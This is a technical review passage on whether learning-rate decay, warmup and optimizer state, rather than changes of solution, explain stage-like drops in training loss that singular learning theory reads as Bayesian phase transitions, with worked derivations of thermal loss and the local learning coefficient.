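# Learning-Rate Schedules, Warmup and Optimizer State as Confounds in Reading Training Stages as Phase Transitions

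## Training stages, Bayesian phase transitions and the optimizer's settings

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step to lower the loss, a measure of how badly the network predicts its training data. For a language model, the loss is the average negative log-probability the model gives to the actual next word over a large amount of text. The loss often falls unevenly during training. It stays nearly flat for a while, drops within a short stretch, and flattens out again. Test scores and estimates of a network's complexity can change in the same way. A *training stage* is a stretch of training marked off by such plateaus or sharp changes, whatever their cause.

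Researchers who study how networks develop would like to interpret these stages as changes in what the network computes. Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that originated with Sumio Watanabe, makes this interpretation precise by treating a stage as the counterpart of a phase transition, in which probability moves suddenly from one kind of solution to another. But a stage could also come from the training procedure. Practitioners change the step size during training, and the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into steps) retains information from earlier steps. Either can change the shape of the training curve while the network continues to solve the task in the same way. Distinguishing these explanations requires some knowledge of both the training procedure and the theory.

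### How an optimizer moves the weights

The simplest training rule is gradient descent. At each step it computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss L rises fastest, and moves the weights w a little way in the opposite direction:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η∇L(wₜ)

The number η is the learning rate, or step size. Computing the exact gradient requires a pass through all the data, which takes too much computation to repeat at every step on a large dataset. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) therefore uses a minibatch, a small random sample of examples, to compute a noisy gradient gₜ = ∇L(wₜ) + ξₜ, where ξₜ is the noise. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) writes the update in this form, which shows that η multiplies both the slope and the noise. Changing the learning rate therefore changes both how fast the weights move down the slope and how strongly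 minibatch noise perturbs them.

Many large networks train with Adam or a relative of it. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, gave the optimizer two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square:

mₜ = β₁mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)gₜ

vₜ = β₂vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)gₜ²

Both averages start at zero, which makes them too small in the first steps, so Adam divides out the shortfall:

m̂ₜ = mₜ / (1 − β₁ᵗ),  v̂ₜ = vₜ / (1 − β₂ᵗ)

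It then takes the step

wₜ = wₜ₋₁ − η m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε)

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square. Kingma and Ba recommended η = 0.001, β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, with ε = 10⁻⁸ to prevent division by zero. A running average with coefficient β covers roughly the last 1/(1 − β) steps, so at these settings Adam averages the gradient over about ten steps and its square over about a thousand. The two averages make up the *optimizer state*, the values an optimizer stores between steps. Two copies of a network with identical weights but different optimizer states will take different next steps.

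Dividing by √v̂ₜ is a form of preconditioning, or rescaling the step separately in each direction. Multiplying every gradient by a hundred leaves the step unchanged. The ratio m̂ₜ/√v̂ₜ seldom exceeds one in size, so a weight rarely moves by much more than η at a time. If the gradient keeps its sign, the weight moves by nearly the full η. If noise keeps flipping the sign, the average gradient shrinks while the average square does not, and the steps become small. Kingma and Ba noted that this tends to happen near an optimum, and called it a form of automatic annealing because Adam's steps can shrink even while η stays constant. At the first step of training, t = 1, the corrected averages are just g and g², so every weight moves by about η, however small its gradient was.

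In practice, η rarely stays constant. The *learning-rate schedule* is the rule that sets it at each step. Usually a *warmup* raises the rate from near zero to its peak, a long main part follows, and a *decay* (or cooldown) lowers the rate again. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical current example. Its dense language model, with 8.6 billion weights, trained for 3,000,000 steps in the first part of its pre-training. The optimizer was AdamW, which is Adam with an extra pull of the weights toward zero. The learning rate rose linearly to 3 × 10⁻⁴ over 2,000 steps, stayed there, and fell to zero over the last 100,000. This shape is called warmup-stable-decay, or WSD. During the decay, the rate was its peak value multiplied by one minus the square root of the fraction of the decay completed, so it had already halved a quarter of the way through.

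A long stretch at a constant learning rate lets engineers branch off a copy of the model and decay the learning rate on the copy alone. The LLM-jp engineers did so three times, with decays ending at about 2.1, 4.2 and 6.3 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one). Test scores rose rapidly in each branch once the decay had begun. Scores jumped again at the end of the second part of pre-training, when a decay started at around 10 trillion tokens, and they jumped most on tests such as GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The engineers had set the timing of all these jumps in advance, but someone who saw only the score curve might well conclude that the model had just acquired a new mathematical skill.

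Other interventions may coincide with a change in the learning rate. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a training run in which the engineers kept the image-reading part of the network frozen until the learning rate began to decay, then started training it. The same run used Muon, an optimizer whose state is a single momentum average, for most weight matrices, and AdamW only for a minority of the weights, such as biases and normalization weights. A sharp change at the start of that decay would have several candidate causes besides a transition between solutions.

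### The posterior and its free energy

The Bayesian learner of singular learning theory takes no steps at all. It starts from a prior φ(w), a probability distribution over all possible weight settings, and after n examples it holds a posterior distribution:

p(w | data) ∝ φ(w) exp(−nLₙ(w))

Here Lₙ(w) is the average negative log-likelihood of the n examples, the same kind of loss as before. As n grows, the exponential lowers the probability of weights that fit the data badly. Probability shifts between regions of weight space without any point moving through that space.

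How much probability does a region U hold? Integrating φ(w) exp(−nLₙ(w)) over U gives the answer up to a common factor, and minus the logarithm of the integral is the region's *free energy*, F. Low free energy means high probability, and the difference in F between two regions is the log of the odds between them. Watanabe derived the large-sample form of this quantity, which Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, sets out for mathematicians new to the field. Up to smaller terms it is

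F = nL + λ log n + lower-order terms

where L is the loss at the best point of the region. In a classical statistical model with d parameters, λ equals d/2, and the second term is the familiar penalty for having many parameters. Neural networks break the classical assumptions, because many different weight settings compute the same function. Such models are called singular, and for them λ can be much smaller than d/2.

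Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, turned λ into a property of one particular solution. Take a local minimum w* of the loss and a small tolerance ε, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss lies within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, so does the volume, according to the law

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the *local learning coefficient*, or LLC. The whole number m, the multiplicity, contributes only a slowly varying logarithm and is often 1.

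In one dimension, if the loss rises as w², the weights within tolerance ε fill an interval of length 2√ε, so the exponent λ is 1/2. If the loss rises as w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), which is wider for small ε, and λ = 1/4. If the loss does not depend on w, the length does not depend on ε, and λ = 0. When the loss is a sum of such terms in separate directions, the exponents add. For example, w₁² + w₂⁴ with a third, unused weight has λ = 3/4, whereas half the parameter count would be 3/2. This rule does not cover products. Levine works through a²b², whose minima form two crossing lines, and finds an exponent of 1/2 together with a logarithmic factor. Lau and colleagues also interpret λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights when one halves an already small tolerance. A tightly constrained solution needs more bits, and in this sense is more complex.

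The log n term in the free energy follows, at least roughly, from the volume law. With n examples, the factor exp(−nL) nearly eliminates the contribution of weights whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/n. The remaining weights fill a volume of about n^(−λ) near the minimum, and they all carry the factor exp(−nL), where L is now the minimum loss. The negative logarithm of the volume times this factor is nL + λ log n.

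### Why probability can move suddenly

A *phase*, in this setting, is a region of weight space around one kind of solution, which competes with other regions for posterior probability. Suppose phase A is simple and fits rather badly, while phase B is more complex and fits better. Their free energies are equal when

n ΔL = Δλ log n, or n / log n = Δλ / ΔL

where ΔL is the amount by which B lowers the loss and Δλ the amount by which it raises the LLC. Below this critical sample size the complexity term decides and A holds more probability. Above it the fit decides, since n grows faster than log n. The odds depend exponentially on the difference in free energy, so the handover from A to B can take up a narrow range of n. That is a *Bayesian phase transition*. (A transition can also come from changing a temperature that rescales the loss at fixed n.) If B had both the lower loss and the lower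 LLC, the two leading terms would favour it from the start and there would be nothing to cross. The typical transition therefore goes down in loss and up in LLC.

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, derive the same condition for agents that learn from rewards, with regret (the shortfall from the best achievable reward) in place of loss. They acknowledge that the formula applies to very large n, while the crossing happens at some finite n, where the neglected terms may matter. They also note that a different prior can delay or remove a transition. They consider it an empirical question whether the leading terms suffice in a given case.

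### Pentagons and hexagons

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, put that question to a network small enough for exact answers. Elhage and colleagues had introduced the model in 2022 to study superposition, the packing of more features into a network than it has dimensions. In the version that matters here, the network receives six input numbers, squeezes them into two, and tries to reconstruct the six:

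f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each training example has one active input, picked at random, with a strength drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The matrix W has six columns, one per input, and each column can be drawn as an arrow in the plane. Chen and colleagues proved that certain regular polygons are critical points of the loss, where the gradient is zero. In the pentagon, five arrows of equal length point to the corners of a regular pentagon and the network ignores the sixth input. In the hexagon, the network represents all six inputs.

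The LLC (λ) of the hexagon and of the pentagon is half the number of directions in which the loss is quadratic. The model has 18 parameters, twelve in W and six biases. Rotating all the arrows together leaves the loss unchanged, so at the hexagon one direction is free and the other 17 are quadratic, which gives λ = 17/2 = 8.5. At the pentagon, the ignored arrow and its bias can also move within limits without changing the loss. This frees three more directions, leaving 14 quadratic ones and λ = 7. The stated loss falls from 0.06874 at the pentagon to 0.04819 at the hexagon.

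With ΔL = 0.02055 and Δλ = 1.5, n / log n must be about 73 at the critical sample size, so n is about 445. Chen and colleagues also account for their prior, a standard normal distribution that makes large weights improbable. Because the hexagon's weights are larger than the pentagon's, this adds 2.75 to the hexagon's free energy and moves the predicted transition to n = 601. They then sampled the actual posterior using Markov chain Monte Carlo, which visits weight settings in proportion to their probability, with ten fresh datasets at each sample size. The sampled posterior shifted from pentagons to hexagons between n = 600 and n = 700.

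The match is less impressive than it looks. Chen and colleagues define the likelihood of an example as proportional to exp(−½‖x − f(x)‖²), with a factor of one half, and then drop the half when they write down the population loss. The free energy formula calls for the negative log-likelihood, in which the gap between the two polygons is only half as large. Restoring the factor roughly doubles the predictions:

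| Predicted critical n | Loss gap as stated (0.02055) | Loss gap with the factor ½ (0.01028) |
|---|---|---|
| Leading terms only | about 445 | about 1,010 |
| With the prior term | 601 | about 1,320 |

If the sampler used the likelihood as written, the corrected formula puts the transition at about twice the sample size where it occurred. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because the formula omits other constants as big as the prior term. Every quadratic direction contributes −½ log 2π to the free energy. The hexagon has three more such directions than the pentagon, and their combined contribution of −2.76 happens to cancel the prior term almost exactly. Curvature and the extent of the pentagon's free directions would also contribute, and constants totalling about −3 would lower the predicted crossing to where the sampler found it. The experiment establishes that the posterior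 moves from the simpler polygon to the more complex one at a sample size of the predicted order, but the agreement between 601 and the observed range deserves little weight.

### From the posterior to a training run

Chen and colleagues also trained the toy model with minibatch SGD on 1,000 examples, using a learning rate of 0.005 and minibatches of 20. They started the weights close to a square, a solution with four arrows, because a run from there was likely to pass through several high-loss critical points. The loss fell in steps, with plateaus at the loss values of the classified polygons. In the run they show first, the arrows passed from one variant of the square to another and then to the pentagon. Each time the loss dropped, the estimated LLC jumped, a pattern they call opposing staircases.

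A rapid change of this sort during training is called a *dynamical transition*, a term that implies nothing about a posterior. Chen and colleagues proposed the *Bayesian antecedent hypothesis* that every dynamical transition from one phase to another has an underlying Bayesian phase transition between the same two phases. They compared free energy curves for the transitions they observed and concluded that all of them probably have such an antecedent, with two possible exceptions at very small n, where the comparison was inconclusive.

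Most of the runs had no transition. An appendix gives seven further examples, the only ones among 30 random seeds. The LLC estimates were negative at the most degenerate squares, so only their ordering is meaningful there. The best-understood Bayesian transition, from pentagon to hexagon, never appeared in SGD. The hypothesis allows for this because it runs in one direction only and does not require every Bayesian transition to appear in SGD. A barrier between two regions may also keep SGD from crossing. These runs all used 1,000 examples, and the researchers estimate that at this number the hexagon already has more posterior probability than the pentagon. Runs that reached the pentagon still stayed near it, so the posterior odds did not determine where training ended.

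Elliott and colleagues found opposing staircases in a second setting, an agent that learns to reach cheese in a small grid. The agent at first moved up or left at random and later headed straight for the cheese. The LLC estimate rose quickly whenever the regret dropped. Other groups have reported similar patterns in transformers. In the grid experiments, once the agent had settled on its final strategy, the LLC estimate drifted downward in every run although the agent's behaviour hardly changed, so a change in the estimate need not mean a change in what the agent does.

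If the loss falls and the LLC rises, then ΔL and Δλ have the right signs, and the equation for the critical sample size has a solution whatever their exact values (constants aside). Any event that lowers the loss and raises the LLC estimate will therefore look as though it had a Bayesian antecedent. Lowering the learning rate might do both. The branches of LLM-jp-4 improved as soon as their learning rates began to fall, and Lau and colleagues, who trained an image classifier at several learning rates, obtained lower LLC estimates at the higher rates. They attributed the difference to simpler solutions. But a *schedule-induced event*, a stage-like change that comes from the learning rate or the optimizer while the type of solution stays the same, could in principle produce the same pattern as a *change of solution*, a move to a different phase.

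### What the formula leaves out

Researchers use an idealized Bayesian learner as a model of SGD without claiming that the two are the same. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) describes the usual method, which is to derive predictions about training stages from this model and test them on real networks. Levine calls it a central open question whether the geometry that governs the posterior also governs gradient descent, and Elliott and colleagues also describe the exact relation as an open problem. One difficulty is that the LLC is defined at a local minimum, whereas many training plateaus are near saddle points, where the loss can still decrease in some direction. At a saddle point, the volume of weights with a loss below the tolerance does not shrink to zero with the tolerance, and Levine lists finding a suitable replacement for the LLC as one of the field's unsolved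 problems.

Some results partly connect Bayesian theory to gradient-based training, but they all assume small steps. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking* restates the known result that SGD approximately samples from a tempered posterior, in which the loss term is multiplied by an extra factor, if the steps are small, each minibatch is a tiny part of the data, and the gradient noise varies slowly across parameter space. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) studies gradient steps with added noise at small learning rates and finds that they tend to move toward the more degenerate parts of the set of minima. Ordinary training departs from these conditions most visibly in its step size, which is large for most of the run and which the schedule deliberately changes.

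Nor do plateaus need a posterior to explain them. Levine recounts the exact solution that Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli found for deep linear networks, which are products of matrices with no nonlinearity between them. Under suitable starting conditions such a network learns its target one component at a time. With two matrices, the learned strength a of a component whose final strength is s obeys

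τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

where τ is a time constant. Starting from a small value, a barely moves for a long time and then rises within a window of width about τ/s. Several components with well-separated rises produce a staircase in the loss. The length of each plateau depends on τ and on how small the weights were at the start. In gradient descent with small steps, elapsed time is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, so halving the learning rate doubles the number of steps before each drop.

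To compare changes in the posterior with changes during training, Elliott and colleagues take n to be the number of samples training has consumed so far, which is the minibatch size multiplied by the number of steps. On that reading, the posterior changes at the same n for every learning rate, but the drop in the linear network takes twice as many samples when the learning rate is halved. The polygon runs reused the same 1,000 examples throughout, so their sample size did not change.

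The schedule can also affect how closely training resembles the Bayesian ideal. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports that, in small sequence-prediction tasks, adding warmup and decay could bring the course of training closer to the Bayes-optimal one. A slight change in the number of warmup steps could remove much of this effect.

The formula F = nL + λ log n contains a loss L, a complexity λ and a sample size n. It does not include the learning rate, the warmup length or Adam's averages m and v, all of which affect the training curve. Restarting a network from the same saved weights and data with a tenth of the learning rate changes the curve but leaves every term in the formula unchanged.

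## Why the loss drops when the learning rate decays

Under a warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule, the loss declines slowly through the long constant phase and stays above that of a comparable run on a cosine schedule, which lowers the rate gradually along half a cosine wave. When the decay begins, usually with 10 to 20 per cent of training left, the loss falls sharply, and it often ends below that of the cosine run. In *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler*, Dremov, Hägele and colleagues (2025) lowered the rate in several ways on copies of one language model with 210 million weights. Each time, the validation perplexity (the exponential of the loss on held-out text) roughly followed the shape of the learning-rate curve.

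The loss may drop during the decay because the network learns something it could not learn before, or because it had already made the progress but large steps kept the loss from showing it. The second explanation seems to account for most of the drop in language models, but it clearly does not in some networks.

### The river and the hillsides

*Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) explains the curve by picturing the loss as a steep valley with a river running gently downhill along the bottom. Large steps carry the weights downstream quickly but also bounce them between the hillsides, so they are always some way above the river. With small steps, the weights stay close to the river but travel slowly. Lowering the learning rate at the end reduces the loss by letting the weights settle onto a stretch of river they have already reached.

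The formal version uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, whose eigenvalues measure how sharply the loss curves in different directions. The river is a curve on which the gradient points exactly along the flattest of these directions. In every other direction the loss curves upward by more than some amount γ, with a clear gap between this curvature and the curvature along the river. The river may bend, but only slowly. The simplest example is

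L(x₁, x₂) = ½γx₁² − x₂

Here the river is the line x₁ = 0, and the loss falls steadily as x₂ grows.

Wen and colleagues first prove what happens without noise. Gradient descent that starts on the river stays near it, and after k steps it has travelled about as far as a continuous flow down the river would in time ηk. Doubling the learning rate doubles the progress per step, and as long as the rate stays below a stability limit there is almost no price to pay. Minibatch noise introduces the price. For a straight river, with noise of standard deviation σ in each of the d − 1 steep directions, the expected loss is approximately

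river loss after time ηk + (d − 1)ησ²/2

Wen and colleagues call the two terms the river component and the hill component. A large η makes the river component fall faster but raises the hill component. During the decay, the weights keep moving downstream at a speed set by the current η, while the hill component shrinks at least in proportion to η. If the noise is large compared with the progress along the river, the loss falls much faster during the decay than before it, even though the weights are moving downstream more slowly.

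These theorems cover plain gradient descent with small steps, with or without noise. *Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape* (2026) extends the analysis to gradient descent with momentum. *AMUSE* (2026) reviews experiments that give some direct evidence that the useful progress happens in the flatter directions. In those experiments, updates confined to the few steepest directions failed to reduce the training loss, whereas updates confined to the remaining directions still worked.

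If the picture is right, a short decay should not harm further training. Wen and colleagues tested this on language models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights by resuming training at the full learning rate from the decayed weights. After decays ending at 50, 100 and 200 billion tokens, the loss was within 0.006 of that of a separate cosine run tuned for each budget. In a comparison on the 0.6-billion-weight model, repeated cosine cycles, which spend far longer at low learning rates, ended with a loss about 0.04 higher.

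### Deriving the thermal loss

The hill component is easiest to understand in a single steep direction. Let the loss be ½ax², where a is the curvature, and let each gradient carry independent noise σξₜ, where ξₜ has mean zero and variance one. The SGD update is then

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − η(axₜ + σξₜ) = (1 − ηa)xₜ − ησξₜ

Squaring both sides and averaging over the noise removes the cross term, because the new noise is independent of the current position. Writing s² for the average of x² gives

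s²ₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηa)²s²ₜ + η²σ²

The slope pulls the weight inward and reduces the spread, while the noise adds to it. After enough steps at a constant rate the two effects balance. Setting s²ₜ₊₁ equal to s²ₜ and solving gives

s² = ησ² / (a(2 − ηa))

The average loss due to the bouncing is half the curvature times this spread:

½as² = ησ² / (2(2 − ηa)) ≈ ησ²/4 when ηa is much smaller than 2

The curvature nearly cancels because a steeper bowl holds the weight closer to the centre but raises the loss at any given distance. With η = 0.01 and σ = 1, a curvature of 1 gives an extra loss of 0.00251 and a curvature of 10 gives 0.00263. The formula fails as ηa approaches 2, where the bouncing grows without limit. If there are several steep directions, their contributions add. This exact calculation gives half the hill term that Wen and colleagues state, but both are proportional to η, which matters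 most here.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training*, call this extra loss *thermal loss*. It depends on the learning rate much as the energy of an atom vibrating on a spring depends on temperature. The stiffness of the spring, which corresponds to the curvature of the loss, has no effect in either case. Temperature in this analogy describes how far SGD spreads the weights, and it need not equal the temperature of a Bayesian posterior. Liu and colleagues also analyze sign descent, in which every weight moves up or down by exactly η according to the sign of its noisy gradient. Adam behaves this way if neither of its running averages has memory. The thermal loss is then √(π/32) ση in each direction, which is still proportional to η and independent of the curvature.

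### A measurement on GPT-2

Liu and colleagues tested the proportionality on GPT-2-small, a language model with 124 million weights, which they trained with Adam. The rate rose to 6 × 10⁻⁴ over 2,000 steps, stayed there for 7,000, and then fell along a cosine curve over the last 1,000 to a final value η_min. Only η_min differed between runs. For the larger values of η_min, the final validation loss lay on a straight line:

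final loss = 3.145 + 110 η_min

A run that kept the full learning rate to the end would therefore have a thermal loss of 110 × 0.0006 = 0.066, about 2 per cent of its total loss of 3.211.

The fit assumes that all the runs ended at about the same place along the river, which seems reasonable because the learning rates sum to about 5.4 over a run without decay and about 5.1 over a run that decays to zero. The experiment supports the straight line, but its slope of 110 is a fitted number that the theory did not predict. Liu and colleagues combined the slope with an estimate of the gradient noise and the sign-descent formula, and inferred that the model has about 5 million valley directions, equal to 4 per cent of its weights. They did not count the steep directions separately, so this figure does not test the theory.

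Since the thermal loss does not depend on curvature, its size should not depend on how long the constant phase lasted, even if the valley has narrowed. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports a result that fits this fairly well in another kind of model, which generates text by repairing corrupted tokens. Annealing the learning rate improved the loss by a nearly constant 2.45 per cent and left the best batch size and learning rate largely unchanged. The theory predicts a constant amount rather than a constant percentage, but the two would be hard to tell apart over a modest range of losses.

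### Why a very fast decay breaks the line

The GPT-2 runs departed from the line at the lowest final rates. The final loss was lowest at η_min of about 5 × 10⁻⁵, and decaying further raised it. The derivation above assumed that the spread of the weights had reached its balance, which takes time. After a sudden cut to a rate η, the gap between the actual thermal loss and its new balance shrinks by a factor of about 1 − 2aη at each step, so most of the gap disappears after roughly 1/(2aη) steps. At η = 0.1, that means two or three steps for a direction with curvature 2, but about 500 for one with curvature 0.01.

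A lower rate therefore reduces the level toward which the thermal loss falls, but also slows the fall. If the rate decays to a tiny value too quickly, the parameters stop moving along the less steep valley directions before they have settled, and the excess loss in those directions remains. Liu and colleagues found that this remaining loss was about zero when the decay lasted at least 3,000 steps. The upturn is not universal either. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026), stopping the decay at a higher final rate consistently gave a higher loss than decaying to zero.

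The best compromise for a single curvature a follows from choosing, at every step, the rate that shrinks the spread most. Both Wen and colleagues and Liu and colleagues obtain

ηₜ = (η/2) / (1 + aηt/2)

where t counts steps from the start of the decay. The rate halves at once and afterwards falls roughly as 1/t, so it would take infinitely long to reach zero. The square-root decay used for LLM-jp-4 also drops quickly at first and more gently later.

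Dremov and colleagues studied the same trade-off on real models. For each decay shape, they trained nine copies from one checkpoint, each with the data in a different order, and averaged their weights. Compared with shapes that dropped early, shapes that kept the rate high for longer produced a better average but a larger gap in loss between the copies and that average. In river-valley terms, keeping the rate high for longer made more progress downstream but left more bouncing in each copy. The settings of Adam's running averages mattered about as much as the shape, so how much the loss drops during decay also depends on the optimizer state.

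### Uncertain words and steep directions

Why should a language model's loss have such different curvatures? Wen and colleagues trace the steep directions to words that cannot be predicted with certainty. They invented a toy language made up of cities and the names of their residents, in which each city has its own distribution of names. The model is a table of scores, one for each pair of city and name, which a softmax turns into probabilities. At the optimum, the curvatures belonging to a city add up to

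U = 1 − Σⱼ pⱼ²

where pⱼ is the share of residents with name j. This is the chance that two residents picked at random have different names. In a city where 99 per cent are called Ken and the rest share one other name, U is about 0.02. With ten equally common names it is 0.9, or 45 times as large. Learning the Kens belongs to the river, and learning the mixed cities to the hillsides.

Gradient noise can explain why the mixed cities should gain more from a decay, but curvature by itself cannot, because it cancels out of the thermal loss. At the optimum, the gradient from one randomly drawn resident has a total variance of exactly U, so under the formula ησ²/4 the mixed city has 45 times as much thermal loss as the city of Kens.

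The toy model, trained on 1,800 cities of each type, reproduced the WSD curve, and the mixed cities improved much more than the predictable ones during the decay. Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-2 on sentences about the same kind of cities, once at a constant rate and once with a decay. The more varied a city's names, the more the decay tended to help, with a moderate rank correlation of 0.388. On the predictable cities, the decayed model did slightly worse on average than the constant-rate model.

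Wen and colleagues describe this as the model learning the uncertain words better during the decay phase. In the toy model, at least, this learning is calibration. The scores already fluctuate around the correct frequencies, and smaller steps reduce the fluctuation. The thermal account predicts this gain on uncertain words, so the gain is not evidence of a new internal computation.

### The same drop in an image classifier

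Uncertainty about words cannot be the whole explanation, because the drop also occurs without language. *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay* (Belloni, Noci and Orvieto, 2026) compared a language model of 160 million weights with a small convolutional network of 334,000 weights that sorts photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, into ten classes. In both, the loss fell modestly while the learning rate was constant and then suddenly when it decayed. To match a cosine schedule, the image network needed a decay lasting 35 per cent of training, compared with 20 per cent for the language model. Image labels can also be ambiguous, so some version of the uncertainty argument may still hold, but the drop requires neither text nor a transformer.

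Belloni and colleagues also found that in both networks the sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, rose as the learning rate fell. Early in the decay, the weights moved along directions of higher curvature than just before it. The network seems to descend into a narrower part of the landscape, which it could not have entered with larger steps. A fixed valley leaves out this change in shape, but the thermal loss remains proportional to η because the curvature cancels.

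### A drop without any phases

Least-squares regression offers a cleaner test because its posterior is known exactly. With a linear model, Gaussian label noise and a Gaussian prior, the posterior is a single Gaussian at every sample size. As data accumulate, its centre moves and its width shrinks, but there are no separate regions between which probability could jump. The local learning coefficient is half the number of directions in which the inputs vary, and changing the learning rate does not affect it.

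Colomban, Bach and Schaipp (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk of Learning-Rate Schedules for Least-Squares Regression with Discretely Distributed Features*, calculated what SGD does on this problem when each step uses a fresh example. To make the calculation exact they let each input point along just one eigenvector of the data. The excess loss splits into a bias, which remains from the starting point, and a variance, which comes from label noise. At a constant learning rate the bias fades away while the variance settles at approximately

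ησ² Tr(H)/4

where σ² is now the variance of the label noise and Tr(H) the total variance of the inputs. This is the thermal loss ησ²/4 once more, summed over all directions.

If the rate instead falls linearly to zero over any fixed fraction of the run, the final variance tends to zero as the run gets longer. The bias is slightly larger, because the smaller steps cover less distance. For one of the settings that Colomban and colleagues simulate, the formulas give an increase of about 19 per cent when the decay takes up the last fifth of the run. A long run therefore starts its decay with the full thermal loss and ends with almost none, so a WSD drop occurs even though the problem has no phases.

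The drop can also occur without random noise. For the loss |x|, the gradient is always +1 or −1, so gradient descent at a constant learning rate η eventually jumps back and forth across zero between two points a distance η apart, with an average loss of η/2. *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports the sudden drop in upper and lower bounds on the error of convex problems, which have no separate valleys, and in a small regression problem with kinks like that of |x|. The drop in the upper bound was clearest when the gradients did not shrink during training. This bound closely resembled the loss curve of a 210-million-weight language model under the same schedules.

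A drop in loss as the learning rate decays is therefore not by itself evidence of a phase transition, though a deep network could still undergo one during decay.

### What networks learn only at small steps

In some experiments, the decay clearly does cause the network to learn something. Li, Wei and Ma (2019), in *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate*, added a small patch to many CIFAR-10 images. A network that memorized the patch could use it to identify the class. About 64 per cent of the images had both the photograph and the patch, 16 per cent only the patch, and the rest only the photograph. A network trained with a small learning rate memorized the patch almost at once. A network trained with a large rate did not use the patch until the rate fell at epoch 30 (an epoch is one pass through the data), and only then learned to classify the patch-only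 images.

In another run, Li and colleagues kept the learning rate small throughout but added noise to the network's internal signals, then reduced that noise at epoch 30. This network, too, learned the patch only afterwards, which identifies the reduction in noise as the cause. They also proved a similar result for a two-layer network. With a large learning rate and noisy gradients, this network can learn a pattern that a straight boundary can separate, but the noise keeps disrupting the precise arrangement of active units that a more intricate pattern requires. In such a case the schedule determines when the loss drops, but the drop still reflects a change in the network's solution.

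*How Does Learning Rate Decay Help Modern Neural Networks?* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reaches a similar view using an artificial dataset that contained simple and complex patterns. At the large learning rate the network soon learned the simple patterns, and most of the gain after the decay came from the complex ones. The paper also reports on a ResNet-50 image classifier trained with two decays on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Accuracy rose from 54 to 69 per cent after the first decay and to 76 per cent after the second, but the later gains carried over less well to other image datasets. The ImageNet result is weaker evidence, because gains could transfer less for many reasons.

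Kaichao You and colleagues went further and rejected oscillation as an explanation of the drop. When they trained on CIFAR-10 with exact gradients from the whole dataset, decaying the rate brought almost no benefit. With minibatches the benefit was clear, but the network's best results before the decay never came near those after it. The researchers expected the two to be close if the weights were merely bouncing around a minimum. The thermal account predicts both findings. Exact gradients have no noise (σ = 0) and so no thermal loss. With minibatches, the weights bounce in so many directions at once that they would never be near the bottom in all of them at the same moment, and their combined loss hardly varies. For N independent directions of equal noise, its relative fluctuation is √(2/N), or about 0.06 per cent when N is 5 million.

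Newer cooldown studies have not settled what happens inside language models during the decay. Dremov and colleagues looked for improvements in internal features but reached no useful conclusion, and they list the mechanistic changes as an open question. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, two measures of how the model arranges its representations showed no consistent trend with the final learning rate, even though the loss did. This would be expected if the type of solution stayed the same, but two summary measures could easily miss a local change.

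### How much of the drop each account covers

In least-squares regression, the thermal account explains the entire drop, and the bias ends slightly higher than it would have without a decay. For GPT-2-small, it explains a loss drop of about 0.06 when the rate falls from 6 × 10⁻⁴ to 5 × 10⁻⁵. Ordinary progress along the river lowers the loss somewhat further. The learning rates of those last 1,000 steps add up to about 540 steps at the full rate, so this further drop should be roughly what 540 more steps of the constant phase would have produced.

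New learning at small steps could still account for some of the 0.06. A major ability that appeared only below a particular learning rate would put a kink in the line, and Liu and colleagues report none at the larger final rates. But the average loss over web text is insensitive to narrower skills. If a new skill lowered the loss by 2 on one token in a thousand, the average would fall by 0.002, about 3 per cent of the drop, which would be hard to see in a straight-line fit.

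For the patch images of Li et al., the proportions are reversed, because a network that had ignored the patch could not classify images containing only the patch. The ImageNet classifier probably lies in between, but You et al. did not measure the thermal share of its gains.

Gains in test scores are even harder to attribute to a cause. A new mathematical skill might explain the jump in LLM-jp-4's GSM8K scores, but so could small improvements, because a score that counts only fully correct answers magnifies them. If the loss falls by 0.01 per token over a 100-token solution, the probability of producing that exact solution rises by a factor of e, about 2.7, even if the model solves the problem in the same way as before.

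## Learning-rate decay as cooling of a posterior

Minibatch noise scatters the weights around a solution, and lowering the learning rate reduces the scatter. Lowering the temperature of a Bayesian posterior contracts it in much the same way, and can also shift probability from one phase to another. If SGD behaved like such a posterior, learning-rate decay could cause a Bayesian phase transition. The loss would then fall partly through cooling within a phase and partly through the change of phase, and singular learning theory gives the size of each contribution.

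### The tempered posterior

A *tempered posterior* has an extra factor β in the exponent:

p_β(w | data) ∝ φ(w) exp(−nβLₙ(w))

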